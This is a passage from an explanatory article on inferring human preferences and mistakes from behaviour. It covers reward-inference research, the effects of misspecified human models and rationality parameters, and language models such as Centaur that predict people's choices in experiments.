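Even if the fifth step fails, the fourth still leaves a sensible explanation and its opposite about equally simple.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the two researchers call normative assumptions, which cannot be learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

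One example is a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and think, from the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Both explanations make the call rational, although the two goals are opposites in this hand.

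An observer who could see how Alice reached her decision might be able to tell what she wants. A calculation based on the cards would suggest that she wants the money, and one based on Bob's manner would suggest that she wants him to win. But the observer would still have to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano simplifies the problem as much as possible. He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The system must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this "the easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open.

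Training a more accurate fitted model does not separate what people want from their mistakes. A model that predicts the dishes perfectly has a loss of zero under all three explanations, so training cannot distinguish between them. A system that copied this model would do exactly what the person does, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it needs a way to identify which actions to change. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair".

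Building the errors into the model is difficult too. Christiano doubts that describing all the ways people depart from their goals would be easier than describing all their behaviour. He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of error is roughly right. He does not expect this to work for designing a city or running a company.

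### What three modest assumptions rule out

Shah and colleagues looked for assumptions weak enough to be believable and strong enough to make the problem solvable. The first is that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. The second is that people are close to rational, which is most plausible for easy tasks. The third is that, in some tasks, observers know what the person wants. The table shows how each assumption affects the unwanted explanations.

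| Assumption | Wants the opposite and always errs | Wants nothing and follows habits | Wants every act for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans alike across similar tasks | Still possible | Less plausible | Still possible |
| Planner is close to rational | Ruled out | Ruled out | Still possible |
| Some goals are known, and the person plans alike elsewhere | Ruled out | Ruled out | Still possible |

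If a person washes dishes by hand at home and loads the dishwasher at a friend's house, the single goal of having clean dishes explains both. Explaining the behaviour by habit requires a separate rule for each kitchen, so it becomes less plausible as the number of tasks grows. But someone who wants dirty dishes and always mistakenly acts against that goal would also wash them in both kitchens.

Assuming that people are close to rational rules out the explanation that they always fail to get what they want. It rules out the habit explanation, in which a person wants nothing, only if the assumption applies to the planner, which must then choose well for any goal it is given. If the assumption applied only to the person's behaviour, the habit explanation would remain possible, because a person who wants nothing cannot choose badly.

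An observer who knows some of a person's goals can learn how that person plans, and use this to infer their other goals. Suppose the observer knows that the person wants a tidy desk, and sees them tidy it. The person evidently takes actions that serve their goals. If they plan the same way when they wash the dishes, they probably want clean dishes.

None of the three assumptions rules out a person who wants every act for its own sake. Ruling that out requires a limit on what people can want. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah discussed someone who wears a seat belt but eats a lot of cake. A system that assumed perfect rationality could infer that this person minds dying in a crash but not dying from eating cake. With enough distinctions like this, the system could interpret any mistake as a preference.

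The assumptions are also stronger than they look. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Evidence that present bias is stronger for work than for money supports this.

Knowing exactly what a person wants is difficult, even in an experiment. Filan suggests paying participants in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much, however the person feels about money. But this treats any distortion of probabilities as a mistake rather than a preference, which is a normative assumption.

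### Learning the planner from simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a person's planner under these assumptions, and whether learning the planner worked better than assuming one. They used simulated people, so they knew the true rewards.

Each simulated person moved around random 14×14 grids. Seven squares in each grid had positive or negative rewards, and some moves slipped sideways. Six types of people chose without noise: a perfect planner, a short-sighted planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a person who overestimated the chance that a move would succeed, and one who underestimated it. Another six types planned in the same ways but chose with Boltzmann noise.

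The network takes a grid and a reward function and produces a policy. Its layers imitate repeated use of the Bellman equation. Once it had learned a planner, the researchers could infer rewards by adjusting the reward function until the network's policy matched the observed one.

The researchers had 8,000 demonstrations for each type of person, each showing the person's policy for one grid. In one method, the network learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, and the researchers then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. Another method used no known rewards. The network first learned to copy a perfect planner on simulated examples, and the researchers then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

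For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate either a perfect planner or a Boltzmann-rational one, then inferred rewards without adapting the network to the person. They also tried an exact planner, which calculates values directly instead of approximating them with a network. To score each method, they planned perfectly for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plans earned.

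| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Network, learns the planner from some known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Network, starts from perfect planning and adapts | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

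Learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption. Most of its advantage over assuming perfect planning came from people whose behaviour was noisy. For people without noise, the two approaches did about equally well.

The starting point mattered far more than known rewards did. Shah and colleagues also tried a version that adjusted the planner and the rewards in turn. It earned 85.0% of the maximum reward when it started from perfect planning, but −3.9% when it started from random settings. With either start, it predicted about 61% of people's moves in new grids, so its accuracy did not show whether it had found useful rewards. This is the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

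Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's loss of accuracy "dwarfed" the benefit of learning a planner. They based this on the simulated person who planned perfectly. For this person, the exact planner earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards and 86.2% for the network that learned without them. Their appendix lists the 86.2% under the version that adjusts the planner and rewards in turn. The version they call standard, which adjusts both at once, earned 88.5%.

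Their full results do not support such a strong conclusion. Using the network reduced performance by about 10 percentage points for the perfect planner, while learning improved it by about 10 points over the Boltzmann assumption across all twelve people. The exact planner also did worse on average than either learning method.

Its failures seem to come from a wrong assumption about noise. For the noisy version of the perfect planner, it earned only 8.7%, close to the 8.5% earned by the network that assumed perfect planning. An exact planner with the right bias and the right amount of noise might have beaten every method in the table, but Shah and colleagues did not report that test. Their results favour exact planning when designers know how people err and favour learning when designers don't know.

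It was also fairly easy to score well. Shah told Filan that the score depended mainly on finding the square with the highest reward. A system that assumes perfect planning can do this whenever the person eventually reaches that square, even if it is wrong about how the person got there. The task is harder when a short-sighted person never reaches the best square, and every method scored below 88% in that case.

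In the same interview, Shah was fairly confident that inferring a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He preferred an assistant that also reads, asks questions and checks its plans with the user. Asking questions gives the assistant information that behaviour does not, but the assistant still has to decide how far to trust the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their values.

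### People who are still learning what they like

Most methods for inferring preferences assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, so their early choices are a poor guide to their tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) found that what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences depends on how the person learns.

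They first assumed only that the person's choices become nearly as good as the best option on average. An observer can then learn which option is best but not how much the person values the others. Suppose a viewer watches only thrillers on a streaming service. The viewing record would be the same whether the viewer disliked every other genre or liked all genres equally. If the service ran out of thrillers, it would have no basis for choosing what else to suggest.

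The observer can still do almost as well as the viewer by recommending whatever the viewer last watched. If rewards are between 0 and 1, this rule's total loss is at most 1 more than the viewer's. However, copying the viewer does not help them discover anything better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then assumed that the viewer follows the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β, and that their estimates of how much they like each genre gradually become accurate. The observer can now recover the value of every option from how often the viewer chooses it:

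estimated value of a = (1/β) × (ln share of a − average of ln share over all options)

This formula sets the average value to zero, because choices reveal only differences in value. If the viewer chooses thrillers 80 times and comedies 20 times, and β = 1, the estimates are 0.69 for thrillers and −0.69 for comedies. As the record grows, the early experiments matter less and the average error shrinks towards zero.

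The assumption about noise makes the second result stronger. A viewer who sometimes picks a less preferred genre reveals how much they like it, much as known biases revealed rewards in Chan and colleagues' simulations. But the observer still has to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann rule is a poor model of bounded rationality, because following it perfectly requires knowing the exact value of every option.

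### Which uses depend on the answer

A system that only predicts behaviour doesn't need to separate wishes from mistakes. If the robot just needs to stay away from the sink while the person is washing up, all three explanations work equally well. The same is true of collaboration when the goal is known. In Overcooked, the rules define the score, so an AI cook only needs to predict what its partner will do.

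The distinction can matter for predictions about new situations. If someone installs a dishwasher, a person who wants clean dishes will probably use it, while a person with a fixed habit will keep washing by hand. The robot's designers can wait and see which prediction is right. But no such test could separate the person who wants clean dishes from the one who wants dirty dishes and always errs, because they would behave identically with the dishwasher too.

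The problem is most serious when a system gives advice, acts on someone's behalf or tries to improve on their choices. Economists also face it when judging whether a policy makes people better off. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish car buyers' preferences from their purchases under a high tax on new cars. It found that a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce pollution. If Denmark made the change, economists could check the predictions about revenue and pollution. But sales figures could not show whether buyers were better off, because that depends on whether their purchases reflected what they wanted.

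## How much harm a wrong model of the person does

No model of a person is exactly right, so designers need to know how quickly a system's conclusions get worse as its model departs from the person. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a system with the wrong model sometimes did worse than one that ignored behaviour. This can still happen when the model predicts behaviour well.

In Steinhardt and Evans's example, someone has nine days to finish a paper. Each day the writer can relax or work, and working lowers their total reward by 1. The reward for finishing shrinks slightly with each day of delay, so a perfect planner who wanted to finish would work on the first day, but this writer waits until the last day.

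Steinhardt and Evans compared two systems that inferred how much the writer cared about finishing. One assumed perfect planning apart from random slips. After six days with the work unfinished, it assigned a very high probability to finishing not being worth the effort to the writer. When the writer finished on the last day, it attributed the whole record to random slips, and its estimate returned to roughly its starting value. The other system allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to the writer not caring.

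Predictive accuracy is a poor safeguard against a wrong model of the person. For example, someone might spend 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99%. Training that rewards only accuracy would then favour the wrong explanation.

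One could object that a system that understands the goal should also predict the details better, such as which chapters a student revises before an exam. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but point out that a similar expectation failed in language modelling, where models that treated a sentence as a simple chain of words predicted the next word better than models built on grammatical structure. They suggest that designers could concentrate on the predictions most closely tied to what the person wants. In the example, that would be the prediction for day 100.

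### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct human model leads to a nearly correct reward function. They measured the human model's error by the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and the reward function's error by the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters.

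The first result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model and any record of behaviour, one can construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones. Yet the inferred reward function is far from this person's true one, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

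In a version of their example, a person sets a slider between 0 and 1, and some people prefer low settings while others prefer high ones. The system assumes that everyone follows the Boltzmann rule, sees one person choose exactly 1, and concludes that this person prefers high settings. But if people who prefer low settings are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in a tiny interval ending at 1, the choice is overwhelming evidence that the person prefers low settings. If the interval covers a trillionth of the scale, these people choose a setting in it only about 6 times in 10,000, so the assumed model still describes their choices almost perfectly.

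Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect the exact action recorded but not the actions close to it. A real person drawn to a setting of 1 would probably also be drawn to 0.999.

Their second result is more encouraging, but needs two assumptions. One is that a single reward function explains the person's behaviour best. The other, called strong log-concavity, concerns the logarithm of the probability of each action. As the reward parameters change, this logarithm must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Under these assumptions:

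average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

If the human model is nearly right, the true reward function fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. If the fit also worsens quickly in every direction away from the best-fitting function, the true one must be close to it. With c = 0.25 and a divergence of 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.16 on average, which corresponds to an error of 0.4. Cutting the divergence to a quarter of that value would halve this bound on the error.

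### How plausible the assumptions are

The assumption that there is a single best reward function often fails, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Hong and colleagues call the assumption "rather strong" and treat this ambiguity as a separate problem.

They defend log-concavity with an example about ice cream. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But they also describe a small navigation task that breaks the assumption, because moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A fixed habit breaks it too. If someone washes the dishes regardless of what they want, the probability of washing does not change with the reward parameters, so c is 0 and the formula sets no limit on the error.

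Even where the assumption holds, the limit may be too loose to be useful, and it is loosest for people who rarely make mistakes. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. At p = 50%, the curvature is 0.25 and the formula multiplies the divergence by 8. At p = 99%, the curvature is about 0.01 and the multiplier is about 200.

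Hong and colleagues also derived a limit on the divergence when the system assumes the wrong discount factor:

average KL divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in γ) / [(1 − assumed γ) × (1 − true γ)]

One of their tests had five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If a person in this test really had a discount factor of 0.97, the formula would allow a divergence of 500, but the squared error in the reward could not exceed 9 because the system considered only values from 1 to 4. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formulas.

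In that test, simulated people crossed a grid containing lava to reach a goal whose value the system had to infer. They could also stop at a nearer, smaller reward. Some underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. In another test, based on the game Lunar Lander, the system had to infer the location of a landing pad from how simulated pilots flew. Some pilots misjudged the engines, and others were still learning. In all these tests, when the errors in the human model were small, the errors in the inferred reward were small too.

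Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers treated the network as the true human policy. As they mixed more of this policy into a model of a near-perfect pilot, the inferred location of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

These tests were fairly easy, since each had only one unknown number. Mixing in the human policy also moves the model straight towards the truth, whereas designers who improve a model usually correct one error and leave others. The results suggest that the slider example is unrepresentative, but they do not show that every improvement in a human model leads to a better reward function.

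### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined exactly how a person can differ from the assumed model without misleading the system. They assumed unlimited data and used two standards of success. The strict standard requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one, while the lenient standard requires only that the two functions have the same best policies.

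They studied perfect planning, Boltzmann rationality and a third common model, maximum causal entropy. In this model, people maximise their reward plus α times a bonus for being unpredictable. It resembles the Boltzmann rule, but the person also takes into account the randomness of their own later choices, so they may prefer a situation with many acceptable options to one with a single excellent option.

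| Assumed model | Errors tolerated under the strict standard | Errors tolerated under the lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong β | Any pattern of choices in which every action is possible and the best one is always the most common |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α | Some others, with no simple description |

The entry for α comes from a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which notes that the Boltzmann model behaves similarly.

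If a system assumes that a person plans perfectly, any imperfection in their behaviour leads it to infer a reward function whose best policies differ from those of the true one. The system looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is perfect. If that function had the same best policies as the true one, the behaviour would also be perfect under the true one, so the assumption would have been correct.

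The Boltzmann model is much more robust to error. A system that uses it can still find the best policy when it is wrong about how often people make mistakes and which mistakes are most common. But it fails for the student who is late with four papers out of five, because that student's most common action is the wrong one.

Skalse and Abate's first paper did not distinguish small errors from large ones. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), introduced a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They criticise the squared distance that Hong and colleagues used because it does not reflect how much an error matters. For example, multiplying every reward by 1,000 creates a huge distance without changing any decision, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close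 together but lead to opposite decisions. Using their own measure, they conclude that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

A small error in the discount factor can make a system reject a person's true reward function. Suppose entering a room earns 990 points and leaving it one step later loses 1,000. For a person with a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss is worth 990 now, so the two cancel and the person has no reason to seek out the room. A system that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 calculates the later loss as only 980. It predicts that someone with these rewards would seek out the room for the extra 10 points, and it rules out these rewards when the person doesn't. With larger gains and losses, an even smaller error would have the same effect.

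This is consistent with the results from the grid and the lander. In those tests, only one number in the reward function was unknown, so the function could not contain hidden gains and losses that cancel. Designers' prior knowledge of a person's goals can therefore matter as much as the accuracy of their model of the person.

Observing people in several environments can also reduce the harm from a wrong model. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the system choose the environments in which it watches an expert. They prove that the inferred reward function leads to good decisions in the other environments too. If the system is wrong about how random the expert's choices are, the guarantee still holds, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed ideal. The proof requires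 the reward to be a weighted sum of features the designers already know.

### Assuming that people are less reliable than they are

A wrong β does not change how the system ranks policies if the system has unlimited data. It matters much more when there are only a few observations, because β determines how much the system learns from each one.

Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea. The favourite is worth 1 more than the other drink, and the owner's true β is 1, so they choose their favourite 73% of the time. The robot sees them choose coffee once. By Bayes' rule, the odds that coffee is the favourite are now exp(β) to 1, where β is the value the robot assumes.

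The robot has to buy a month's supply of one drink. The right drink scores 1 and the wrong one scores −1. The robot can also ask the owner first, which guarantees the right drink but subtracts 0.2 for annoying the owner, leaving 0.8.

| Assumed β | Robot's confidence in coffee | What the robot does | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too high) | 99.3% | Buys coffee | 0.46 |
| 1 (correct) | 73% | Asks | 0.80 |
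| 0.5 (too low) | 62% | Asks | 0.80 |

With β = 5, the robot treats a single choice as almost conclusive and buys the wrong drink 27% of the time. Underestimating β does no harm at this point, but it can later. After the person chooses coffee three times in a row, a robot with the correct β is 95% confident and buys coffee, for an average result of 0.90. With β = 0.5, it is only 82% confident and still asks, which lowers the average result by about 0.1. This loss is less than a third of the loss from overestimating β after the first coffee.

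Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulations where a system learned what people wanted from their movements around a grid. Overestimating β did far more damage than underestimating it. They give three mathematical reasons:

- If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function fits the data as well as any other, whatever β the system assumes.
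- As the assumed β rises, the system concentrates its belief on fewer reward functions. In the limit, it rules out every reward function that would make the observed choice a mistake.
- If the person does make a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For a mistake that costs 2 units, it is at most 14% with β = 1 and at most 0.005% with β = 5.

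A low β does little harm if people turn out to be reliable, but a high β can lead the system to reject the truth after a person makes a single mistake.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β where possible. They gave simulated people known goals, fitted β to their choices, and used that value to infer unknown goals. When people followed the Boltzmann rule, this worked about as well as knowing the true β. It also helped with short-sighted people, but not with optimists. The best β for an optimist varied with the goal, so a value fitted to one goal did not carry over to another. For some extremely short-sighted people, the fitted model matched behaviour closely, but about equally well for every possible goal, so it could not identify the right one.

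The best β also depends on what the system asks people to do. In one study, seven volunteers showed a simulated robot where to go, using controls that sometimes slipped, and also chose between pairs of routes. Fitting β improved what the system learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the route choices, because people made few mistakes in those. Fitting β helped especially when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request, since it could account for people's trouble with the controls and ask them to compare routes instead. The study was small, and it compared a fitted β with a default of 1, so it did not test directly whether underestimating β is safer with real people.

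In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested how assuming the wrong level of reliability affects a system that learns from experts. Their method estimates how probable different reward functions are, instead of choosing a single one. They simulated experts with four levels of reliability (β), from random to near perfect, and had the system assume each level in turn, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. When data were scarce, the system predicted the best action most accurately if it assumed a β below the true one. With more data, deliberately underestimating β helped less, but a slightly low β still seemed better than a slightly high one.

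Bajgar and colleagues' finding that a wrong β could beat the correct one is surprising, because in an exact Bayesian calculation with accurate starting beliefs, the correct β gives the best decisions on average, as it does for the robot buying coffee. The advantage they found may come from the approximations in their method, or from their measure of success, the probability the system gave to the best action. Their result supports using a cautious β when data are scarce, but it does not show that designers who know the true value should use a lower one.

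### Letting a language model decide which judgements to trust

Lowering β for everyone protects against random slips, but not against errors that most people share. Horter and colleagues lower it only for judgements that a language model rates as likely to be biased. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Most choose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

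The formula for β uses D, the probability of bias that the language model, acting as a judge, assigns to each choice:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (threshold − D)))

Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and a threshold of 0.4 on the larger of their two datasets. A choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of about 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets about 0.05. At the start of training, the first choice has about 19 times as much influence as the second.

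The benefit came from varying β between judgements. Models trained with a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did as badly as the one with a β of 1, because lowering β equally for every judgement leaves the biased ones in the majority. The new method gave unbiased answers 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the original model before any of this training. It still scored 53.5% when five out of six judgements were biased, instead of three out of four.

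The judge also has to look at the answer a person chose. When it did, the score on the smaller dataset was 54.6%. When it considered only whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, the score fell to 9.4%, because the method then gave no extra weight to people who had avoided that bias.

A judge that is wrong in a consistent way is more dangerous than one that makes random errors. Horter and colleagues added random noise to the judge's estimates until it was right only 57% of the time, and the resulting values of β still did slightly more good than harm. But random errors partly cancel out, while a judge that always mistakes careful answers for biased ones would remove the best feedback. For some types of bias, the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and the researchers corrected this by reversing the scores, using 20 examples of each type with known answers. Developers who collect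 opinions about chatbot answers often have no known answers to check against. Language models also pick up human biases in training, so a judge may share the errors it is supposed to detect.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism but argue that they reinterpret people's choices only where psychologists have shown that people choose less rationally. Outside puzzles like the Linda problem, psychologists often disagree about which choices are mistakes. If the judge attributed every purchase of slightly overpriced insurance to bias, the trained model would learn very little about how much people value peace of mind.

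## Whether fitted models hold up outside their data

Designers who fit a model to recorded behaviour usually want to use it on people or situations outside the record. A navigation company might fit a model to a year of trips and predict next month's trips well. The model could still fail when the city introduces a toll, because no trip in the record shows how drivers respond to tolls.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a single language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments on many kinds of behaviour.

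### Centaur's training and tests

Binz and colleagues turned 160 experiments into text. Each transcript covers one participant and contains the instructions, what they saw and every choice they made. The collection, Psych-101, covers about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in tasks ranging from gambling to memory.

The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. They kept these fixed, added 0.15% as many new parameters, and trained only the new ones. They computed the loss only on the parts of the text that recorded human choices. Training took about five days on a single processor.

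For the main test, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with the original Llama and with models that psychologists designed for particular tasks, such as a version of prospect theory for gambles.

Three further tests used experiments that were not in the training data:

- **A new cover story.** In the training data, participants chose spaceships that usually flew to a particular planet, then looked for treasure there. In the test, they rode magic carpets.
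- **A third option.** Participants learned by trial and error which of three options paid best. The most similar training task had two.
- **Logic problems.** These came from a study based on the US law school admission test. The training data contained no logic problems.

The table converts each model's average loss into the typical probability it gave to the choices people made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
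|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments in the main comparison. Its largest lead came when the task gained a third option. The specialised model's settings had been fitted to the two-option task, and it did little better than the 33% expected from random guessing. This counts against the argument that a model with a stated form carries over to new situations more reliably than a fitted one.

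Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play whole sessions by itself, using its own choices as the participant's history. This is a harder test because early errors can affect later choices. In one learning task, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did.

### Learning the task or learning the sequence

A model can predict a person's next choice from the task and from the person's earlier choices, both of which are in the transcript. The earlier choices alone can be enough for a good score. Suppose people in a two-option task repeat their last choice 80% of the time. A model that used only this pattern would assign their actual choices a probability of 61% on average (geometric mean), close to Centaur's average in the main test.

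Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, concluded that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in people's earlier choices. In some tasks, it outperformed the specialised models even without a description of the task. In others, it did worse than those models when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran similar tests at Zhejiang University on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks with the instructions deleted, and on two with everything deleted except the choices. When Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with a false instruction to always answer "J", Centaur did not follow it and again beat the specialised models on all four tasks.

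Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns and does not truly understand instructions. But all three changes made its predictions worse, so it was using at least some of what they removed. The false instruction is also weak evidence, because the transcript showed that the participant pressed other keys as well, and a good predictor of that person should have ignored the instruction too. Centaur's success when given only a list of choices is stronger evidence for their conclusion.

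A supplementary analysis by Binz and colleagues gives similar evidence. In two experiments, one of them choices13k, Centaur predicted choices better than the estimated noise ceiling, which is meant to be the best any model can do. The estimate did not allow for patterns across a person's answers, and Centaur was given that person's earlier answers. When it predicted each answer separately, it did only about as well as the specialised models.

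Oh and Gobet tested the idea on a larger scale, using 27 experiments and eight smaller models that they had trained on the same data. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over random guessing. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than random guessing. They did worse still with only the earlier choices left.

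Oh and Gobet therefore reject the view that these models rely only on earlier choices. They found that Xie and Zhu's result holds for the two sequential tasks in which it appeared, but not on average across the 27 experiments. But their test may overstate how much the task matters. The models had never seen transcripts with the details missing, which could explain why they did worse than guessing. A model trained only on earlier choices might predict much better.

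Relying on past choices can be reasonable because people have habits, but it can lead to wrong predictions when the situation changes. For example, a model that has learned only that a commuter always takes route A will still predict route A after the road closes.

### Predicting choices and explaining them

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of how people think. A commentary, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argues that the tests were not severe enough, and that Centaur lacks basic human limitations and so behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions or simple changes to a task. It also argues that successful prediction would not be an explanation, even if Centaur behaved exactly like a person.

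Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) develop the last objection in *Not Even Wrong*. A theory of memory should rule some results out, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur's method could have learned that pattern just as easily as the real one, so its success does not explain why people remember short lists better.

Binz and colleagues checked that Centaur had learned something specific to people. In a set of economic games, it correctly predicted 64% of people's responses but only 35% of those of an artificial agent with matching statistics, so the trained model does not fit everything. However, Orr and colleagues argue that the same training would probably have worked on the artificial agent's responses, and this test does not rule that out.

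Orr and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested people on the text versions of the experiments that Centaur receives as input. In one of these experiments, participants press a key for some signals and hold back for others. They make mistakes because they have to react quickly, but a written description of a signal doesn't tempt anyone to press too soon. Centaur can predict these mistakes without being under any similar time pressure.

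In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about how the spaceship task works, without training them on it. Some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. If systems with different training fit the data equally well, we cannot tell from the fit alone which of them, if any, makes decisions as people do.

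Accurate predictions can still help researchers find an explanation, as they did for choices between gambles. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products, using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues compared this rule with Centaur's predictions and found that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A new rule that gave some weight to both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

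### Smaller models and unfamiliar experiments

Centaur's tests on new tasks involved only a few experiments. Oh and Gobet tested their models on eighteen experiments that were not in the training data, and the results varied much more than on familiar ones.

| Model | Familiar experiments, new people | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight main trained models | 60% | 45% |
| Worst of the eight | 58% | 36% |
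| Best model without this training | 52% | 42% |

The figures are again typical probabilities. The two columns cover different experiments, so the important comparison is within each column. All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's trained models beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. For most of them, then, training on 160 experiments helped less on a new task than starting from a larger model.

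Larger models did better on new experiments, with no sign of levelling off. On new participants, small and large models were almost equally accurate, so a designer who chose a model by that measure might have picked a small one that failed on the next task.

Oh and Gobet suggest that more varied experiments would probably help more than additional participants in the same ones. They did not test this, because every subset of their training data included all 160 experiments.

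### Stand-ins for people in economic studies

Economists would like to use AI models to simulate how people will respond to a new policy before it takes effect. Ordinary language models often give the most common human answer, but their answers vary less than people's do. If 60% of households would save a pay rise and 40% would spend it, a model that always answers "save" is right about most households, but a government that relied on it would expect no extra spending.

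Decision models may suit this purpose better. They take a description of a situation and a list of options, and output a probability for each option instead of a written answer. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten decision models with eight language models.

The first comparison used a US survey that asked how households would respond to an unexpected 10% rise or fall in earnings. The researchers gave the models the age, income and other details of 1,000 respondents. The four leading decision models all matched the spread of human answers better than any language model did. Most of the language models did worse than a model that gave all seven possible answers the same probability.

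The second comparison used five economic games. In one, players choose how many of 100 boxes to open. They earn money for each box they open, but lose everything if one of those boxes contains a bomb. The leading decision models again matched the spread of people's answers better than the language models did, in 79 of 80 comparisons, but the language models were better at giving typical answers. Matching the spread was fairly easy in some of these games, because people's answers were close to evenly distributed.

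In the third, real applicants for a call-centre job chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at various wages. As the wage gap changed, the share of people choosing each job shifted gradually. The decision models reproduced this gradual shift, while the language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other.

About 25 to 30% of the applicants seem to have chosen at random. Saxena and colleagues removed this inattention before the comparison, and almost none of the models showed much of it. Anyone predicting real applicants' choices would have to add it back.

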